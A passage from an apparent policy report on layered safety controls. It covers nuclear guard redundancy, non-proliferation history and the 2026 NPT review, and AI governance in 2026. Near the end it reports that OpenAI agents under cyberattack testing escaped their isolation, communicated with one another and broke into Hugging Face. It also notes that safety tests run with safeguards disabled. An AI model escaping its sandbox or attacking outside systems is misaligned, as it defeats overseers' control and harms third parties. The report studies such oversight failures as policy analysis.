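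Penalties can support a norm if they express disapproval and increase with the seriousness of the offence. A small flat fine is riskier because a DNA supplier charged a few hundred dollars for skipping a safety check might treat the fine as a business expense. That would be harder to do with the revenue-based fines proposed in the European Union.

### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear facilities hurried to add guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

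Sagan worried mainly about insiders. Guards know the defences and can let attackers through, and each new guard is another chance to hire someone disloyal. If one recruit in 1,000 were disloyal, a force of 20 would have about a 2 percent chance of including at least one disloyal guard, and a force of 100 about 10 percent. Sagan compared this with adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that all of them will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane.

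Guards may also fail to respond to an alarm because each expects someone else to do it. Managers who feel well protected may become overconfident and take risks they would otherwise avoid, which would offset some of the extra protection.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that no public data show how strong they are and that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, the force as a whole has a chance of

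1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of success, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds then peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead lowered each guard's chance by 15 percent of its current value for each added guard. The combined chance then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly. With a 5 percent reduction, it rises to almost 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

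Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan's illustration left out. Some guards at American power plants told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. Having more colleagues might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a critical task alone. One traitor among five defenders could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among 20 probably would not be.

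Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated the dispute over adding guards in *How a System Backfires* and found that insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and that shirking made the problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, though it left the facility more vulnerable to insiders. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the facility's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew, so the result is mainly a warning against hiring guards faster than managers can vet and supervise them. Bunn had made a similar point about rushed recruitment and guards tired from longer hours.

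Sagan and Bunn later worked together on the question because, as Sagan recalled in a panel transcript (CISAC 2017), their exchange had shown how little good empirical work on insiders existed. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, they report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This supports Sagan's focus on insiders, but it doesn't show that sites with larger guard forces have more thefts.

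### Pledges that delay law, and secrecy that blocks scrutiny

A voluntary pledge can weaken legal control by making a law seem unnecessary. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission accepted the promise instead of proposing a binding limit. In 2008 the average was about 154 grams. In 2009 the European Union set a legal limit of 130 grams, which applied in full only from 2015.

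A company also has a selfish reason to make such a promise. A modest pledge that prevents a strict law saves it money and is easier to abandon later. Politicians may welcome the arrangement because they can announce progress without a fight in parliament.

It is hard to prove that a pledge delayed a law, since nobody knows whether the law would otherwise have passed. Carmakers had fought binding limits before, and their pledge came with an official scheme for monitoring emissions, which later helped show that the promise had failed. Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for legislation, as the voluntary licensing of embryo research did in Britain, but that scheme was a stopgap from the start because a government committee had already recommended a law. A pledge is less likely to displace a law if it has an expiry date, published results and a bill ready in case it fails.

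Secrecy poses a different problem, because some of it is necessary. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", an attack of a specified size and capability. The regulator raised the standard in April 2003 but kept the details classified, since attackers who knew how many people a plant was prepared for could bring more. Bunn cites reports that the assumed attacking force was still far smaller than the four teams that struck on 11 September. Its size determines how much plant owners must spend and how much risk their neighbours must bear, but the neighbours can't challenge it because it is secret.

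Secrecy can also hide a control that doesn't work. If Bruce Blair was right that the Air Force set its missile codes to eight zeros, classification helped protect the missiles from theft, but it also spared the Air Force embarrassment. Letting outsiders with security clearance examine the details and publish only their conclusions can partly solve this problem, but only if they are free to say that a control has failed.

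### Four tests for a designer

The simplest test of whether controls could fail together is whether they are funded separately. A designer can list who pays for each control and count how many would stop after one budget vote. Britain's embryo authority gets most of its money from fees paid by the clinics it inspects, which protects it from spending cuts but makes it depend on those clinics. Combined controls therefore need different kinds of funding.

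Combined controls also need separate sources of information. In the radioactive gauges case, the sellers trusted the buyer's copy of the licence when they could have confirmed it with the regulator. In the CFC-11 case, air measurements over South Korea could reveal emissions even if a factory falsified its records. Separate sources cost more and may disagree, but disagreement is often the earliest sign of trouble.

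Rehearsed failure means deliberately switching off or defeating a control to see whether the others hold. American regulators already stage mock attacks on nuclear plants. Before 2001 each plant faced one about every eight years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, and regulators later made them more frequent and realistic. Guards know when an exercise is happening, so the exercises probably reveal less shirking than normally occurs. Bunn wants people independent of the guard force to design them. CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security* warns against assuming that staff follow security rules, so the exercises should include a cooperative insider and the loss of two controls at once.

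Finally, every known gap needs a named owner with the authority and money to close it. Shared responsibility encourages the shirking that Sagan described, which can occur among agencies as well as guards. For example, if a buyer splits a dangerous DNA order among several suppliers, each could reasonably say that it had checked its own part. The owner of this gap would need to see all the suppliers' orders and be able to stop a shipment.

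## Nuclear weapons: the longest-running layered regime

No single organisation is responsible for closing every gap in the controls on nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, 48 governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. The United States also protects allies that might otherwise want bombs of their own. Governments added most of these controls after an earlier one failed.

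### The material and how inspectors count it

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form a bomb requires, so a state has to enrich it, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a weapon normally uses about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and engineers must dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract it. Both routes need costly plants and equipment that few companies make. The basic principles of a bomb have been public for decades, so the main obstacle to building one is getting the fissile material.

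The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They measure the material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb.

| Material | One significant quantity | Time in which inspectors aim to detect a diversion |
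|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times are shorter for material that a state could turn into a bomb quickly. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

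Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a power reactor, but in a plant that handles powders and liquids, every measurement has some error. A large plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Someone could steal enough plutonium for a bomb, and the loss would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

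Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. Cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the cameras stop for months, inspectors may have to measure everything again, and even then they may not learn what happened while the cameras were off.

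Safeguards only detect a diversion. The IAEA has no police and cannot seize material, so its work is useful only if other governments respond to an alarm before the bomb is ready.

### The treaty and the pressures behind it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, and the treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

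BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes these obligations as interlocking, so that states accept each because of the others. Non-nuclear members also give one another a reason for restraint. Argentina, for example, can more easily do without a bomb if inspectors are watching Brazil.

The NPT does little to reassure a government that feels threatened. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, which it had begun after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It had also arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France, which would have been legal because the plant would have been under safeguards. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States warned that it would endanger the alliance and American help with power reactors. The treaty gave Washington grounds to object, but South Korea gave way because it depended on American protection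 and money.

### Repairs after failure

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year and published common export rules in 1978. Their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, included France, which didn't join the NPT until 1992. Its rules aren't legally binding until each government writes them into national law.

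The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made an exception to its rules for a valued partner. In 2008, at American urging, it allowed members to sell reactors and fuel to India, which had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors. Supporters pointed out that more Indian reactors would come under safeguards. Critics replied that India was getting the benefits of treaty membership while keeping its bombs.

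Iraq exposed a weakness in the inspections, which checked only that declared material was still in place. It was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much greater powers discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had never declared. One of its methods used giant electromagnets, a technique from the Second World War that exporters had stopped watching for.

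In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that supplements a state's ordinary safeguards. A state with the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can show how far someone has enriched uranium. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. In 1992, suppliers had already made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of major sales and begun to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

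Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around these suppliers. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It ordered parts from workshops in countries with weak export controls and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later and handed over a bomb design it had bought from the network.

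The suppliers' group could not close this gap alone, because some of the workshops were outside its member countries. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of weapons-related items and to make it a crime for private groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Many poorer states still lack the customs officers to enforce it. The suppliers also agreed that governments should be able to stop the sale of an unlisted item if they suspected it was for a bomb.

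These repairs were slow. The suppliers took about four years to publish rules after India's test, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Khan's network had been selling for well over a decade before Resolution 1540. Governments had this time because each programme needed years to produce enough fissile material.

### The evidence that it worked

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the most recent to acquire them, North Korea, held its first test in 2006. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the controls around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

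That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and he was trying to win support for a nuclear test ban. Such estimates also often counted the countries that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one.

Abandoned programmes are better evidence, because they show that some governments did take steps towards a bomb. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security scholar, found in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) that almost 20 states had taken such steps and then stopped. Sweden did so in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, after which inspectors checked its account of the programme. These states stopped for different reasons. South Africa's government faced fewer military threats as the Cold War ended and was preparing to give up white minority rule. The treaty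 probably didn't cause South Africa to disarm, but it gave the government a way to prove that it had.

The same difficulty, which statisticians call a selection effect, affects any comparison between members and non-members. Suppose that, of 100 states, the 90 with no interest in a bomb sign the treaty and the ten that want one refuse. Every member will keep its promise and every weapons programme will be outside the treaty, even if the treaty has not changed any state's plans.

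In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members and tried to account for how inclined each state was to join such agreements. Even with this adjustment, they found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the weapons' spread.

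Sceptics can accept that treaty members are less likely to start weapons programmes but doubt that the treaty is the reason. A government's record of joining treaties may not reveal its private reasons for wanting a bomb, and so few states have tried to build one that a handful of cases can change the result. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also found that members were less likely to start programmes, but saw no sign that the treaty had deterred proliferation worldwide. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 2000 that if the treaty itself prevented proliferation, its supporters should be able to name a country it had stopped, and he could think of none.

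Betts's challenge is hard to meet because the treaty rarely acts alone. South Korea did give up its purchase, but only under pressure from an ally. Real states also sorted themselves less neatly than the 100 in the example. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty and sought weapons anyway. But their membership gave inspectors a right to enter and made their programmes illegal, which helped other governments justify sanctions.

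Sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that their main effect, which this record hides, is to deter states from starting one. In the late 1970s, American laws began to require the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology without adequate safeguards. Using data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme once the threat was credible. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, so when the United States did impose sanctions, they usually failed.

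Miller's account fits South Korea and Taiwan, the two cases he studied closely. The effect of sanctions is harder to separate from that of the suppliers' rules, which tightened in the same years. How firmly the United States held to its threats also depended on its other goals. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the country's enrichment programme, then resumed it in the early 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

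Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the regime worked because the two superpowers cooperated to keep other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. If so, the strength of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on relations between the great powers.

The combined controls probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, mainly by discouraging undecided governments, since they made a weapons programme more expensive and easier to detect. They were much less effective against determined governments with few allies.

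### Arms limits and the 2026 treaty review

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the treaty let each country deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and inspect the other's bases 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, so the two sides went without much of their verification for the treaty's last six years. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

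The American, Chinese and Russian leaders discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement. By Kang's figures, China has more than 600 warheads and the other two countries have over 5,000 each. China wants them to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes President Xi calling for countries to adhere to the NPT.

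The members of the NPT review it about every five years. Some reviews have produced agreements, including a decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely and a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, 2026). In May 2026 the third review in a row ended without an agreed document. In the final dispute, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward.

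Observers disagree about how much the dispute over Iran explains the conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks a single regional dispute deadlocked the conference, as in 2015 and 2022, and that reviews should not focus on such disputes. Wan argues that blaming Iran hides the draft's shortcomings, and the changes to the text support this view. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the draft no longer expressed concern about North Korea or called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. According to Chatham House, the five recognised nuclear states had also forced out language asking them to begin disarmament talks. Even with an agreement on Iran, the document would have required very little of these five states.

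A failed review gives non-nuclear states a reason to think that the five have stopped keeping their side of the bargain, though it doesn't change any member's legal obligations.

### Iran without inspectors

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections and withdrew its staff. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September it agreed on new inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo, but it cancelled them in November. This chronology comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

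Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to check Iran's for about 17 months.

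The IAEA now says it cannot confirm that Iran has not diverted declared material. The agency lacks the information to judge and is not accusing Iran of diversion. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have seen none of Iran's other facilities. They have never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

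A new war began in February, with further strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Four Western governments pressed Iran again on 19 November to readmit inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026).

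The strikes therefore reduced both Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and the world's knowledge of what it has left. Reuters reports that the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the country's other enrichment plants, and according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign of attempts to rebuild them. Whether this was a worthwhile trade-off depends on where the 440 kilograms are and what Iran decides to do. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is a discouraging precedent. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to begin the secret weapons programme that inspectors found ten years later.

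Iran is still a member of the treaty. Its foreign ministry said in late November that it had received no decision to withdraw, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. A senior lawmaker told an Iranian agency that withdrawal bills were already drafted and that parliament could pass one quickly, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. A member needs to give only three months' notice to withdraw.

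### North Korea and nuclear tests

North Korea has shown how a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. Inspection worked, since it exposed the false declaration, but nobody could make North Korea comply without unacceptable risk. A war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, in immediate danger.

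Cooperation against the programme has since declined. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. At the 2026 review, according to Chatham House, Russia pushed to delete the text on North Korean weapons.

North Korea was the last country to test a nuclear weapon, in 2017. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, which stopped testing in 1992, would resume in order to match tests he accused Russia and China of conducting secretly. Both countries deny this. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Russia promises not to test as long as the United States doesn't.

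By late 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear test or said clearly whether it would. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* describes an underground blast in Nevada that used conventional explosives to help scientists recognise hidden tests. The explosives were set off in a large cavity, which muffles seismic waves. In an interview for Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, warned that if one major power tested, others would probably follow. The moratorium depends almost entirely on each state expecting the others to observe it.

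### Which layers still hold

The strongest part of the regime is the difficulty of making fissile material, which would still take a new nuclear state years and require a large plant. Suppliers still restrict exports, inspectors still work in most countries with nuclear plants, and North Korea is the only member to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cultural controls have also held so far. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 or tested one since 2017, although surveys suggest that public aversion to nuclear use is weaker than a taboo.

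Political control has weakened most. According to the Defence Institute, the pressures on the system include the erosion of arms control, Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, doubts about security assurances and the declining influence of the United States. These pressures partly share a cause. Rivalry between the great powers helped end the limits on their own arsenals, monitoring of sanctions on North Korea and agreement at treaty reviews.

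Weaker security assurances could matter more than a failed conference. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, whose launch codes Moscow still held. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. In recent polls, about 70 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own bomb. South Korea has the industry to build one, so American protection is again the control that matters most there.

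### What carries over to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this regime, including an international inspectorate like the IAEA and limits on the supply of advanced chips modelled on those for fissile material. Hatz found that critics of the comparison usually point to differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI has many uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

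Chips are most like fissile material at the point of manufacture. Both are physical products that depend on a few specialised suppliers, so governments can count and restrict them. But counting chips is less informative, because better software lets a developer do more with the same chips every year, while twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 will be just as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years. Even a complete count also doesn't show what the chips are computing.

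Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even if the two are not closely similar, since people can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Secrecy is an example. According to Hatz, Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies inside the American bomb project and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with wartime security, key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, so developers would have little time left for that work.

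Sharing safety technology is also difficult. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing complex safeguards requires close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information about its own systems. Rivals would face the same problem if they tried to develop an AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons together.

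The political lesson of the nuclear regime is probably the one that applies best to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. This fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the nuclear regime, and it suggests that an AI inspectorate set up before then would have little political support. Non-nuclear states have complained since 1970 that the rules protect those who already have the technology, and an AI regime led by a few advanced states would draw the same complaint.

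The hardest part of the nuclear regime to copy may be the way it was repaired after each failure. Those repairs depended on states needing years to acquire the technology, whereas a stolen or published AI model can reach thousands of users within days.

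## Artificial intelligence: the controls in place in 2026 and how they performed

By December 2026, all four layers of control applied to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. But many of the controls were voluntary, and some had not yet taken effect.

| Layer | Control | Binding or voluntary | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Few makers of advanced chips | Neither: a feature of the market | In place |
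| Technical | Checks on where chips are | Would need a law to bind every owner | Proposed |
| Technical | Model safeguards and safety tests | Mostly voluntary | In use |
| Legal | US export controls on chips | Binding | In force, with some licensed sales to China |
| Legal | EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Legal | EU rules for high-risk uses | Binding | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
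| Legal | California's frontier AI law | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| Legal | New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Legal | Illinois laws on AI in employment and therapy | Binding | In force |
| Cultural | Company safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin, partly binding in California | In use |
| Political | White House accord | Voluntary | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
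| Political | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Voluntary | Pledged in September 2026 |
| Political | US–China dialogue and incident channel | A political agreement, not a treaty | Agreed in September 2026 |

### Chips, safeguards and tests

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and only a handful supply the special memory and lithography machines that chip factories need (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government looking for someone training a very large model would have few places to search. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may leave no formal records.

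Several researchers have proposed making chips prove where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would return a reply signed with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time *t* between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × *t* / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which is enough to show that a chip sold to Germany is not in China. The check fails if the owner can extract the chip's key. Barnett wants the check to be always on, with chips that stop working unless they report their location, because an owner could switch off an optional check.

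Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. To measure the most a model can do, they have to turn off some of these safeguards. The tests can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and developers have to rely on isolating the model from the outside world.

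### The laws that bind developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls bind sellers, but an administration can loosen them without a vote in Congress. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the government now allows some sales under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200 processors.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. In July 2026 an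 amending law postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year. The Act is weakest on unreleased models, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the types it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but they also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe.

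New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and bars companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before training a frontier model.

### Company promises and public opinion

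The leading AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In its framework, a company typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the protections it will have in place before a model reaches each level of capability. The company writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and can change the document. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. California can punish a company under state law for breaking its framework, but the law does little to stop the company from adopting a weaker one.

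Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. In 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the pace of development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of their work and for outside evaluators to work inside each company. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could see tests that it never publishes, but under a voluntary scheme the company can also end their access.

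The public seems to favour rules. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But this was a general question asked in calm conditions, and opposition to nuclear weapons was also strongest when people were asked that kind of question. The result doesn't show how people would vote if the rules raised prices or seemed to help China.

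### The accord and the channel to Beijing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump issued an executive order the same day, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the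 vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines added to the accord on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered making the accord legally binding.

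Most experts surveyed in 2024 supported outside audits, but under conditions that the accord doesn't meet. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be effective. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, the figures were 70 to 91 percent. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and face no legal penalty for ignoring them. The survey measured opinion, not results, and fewer than 8 percent of the experts worked in industry.

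The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the summit, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks.

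Governments can use a channel between them to share only what they know. If a company doesn't realise that its model has attacked someone, or decides not to report it, American officials will have nothing to tell Beijing. They therefore need companies to report such attacks reliably before they can promise Beijing reliable information.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models were working as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but agents that should have worked separately communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

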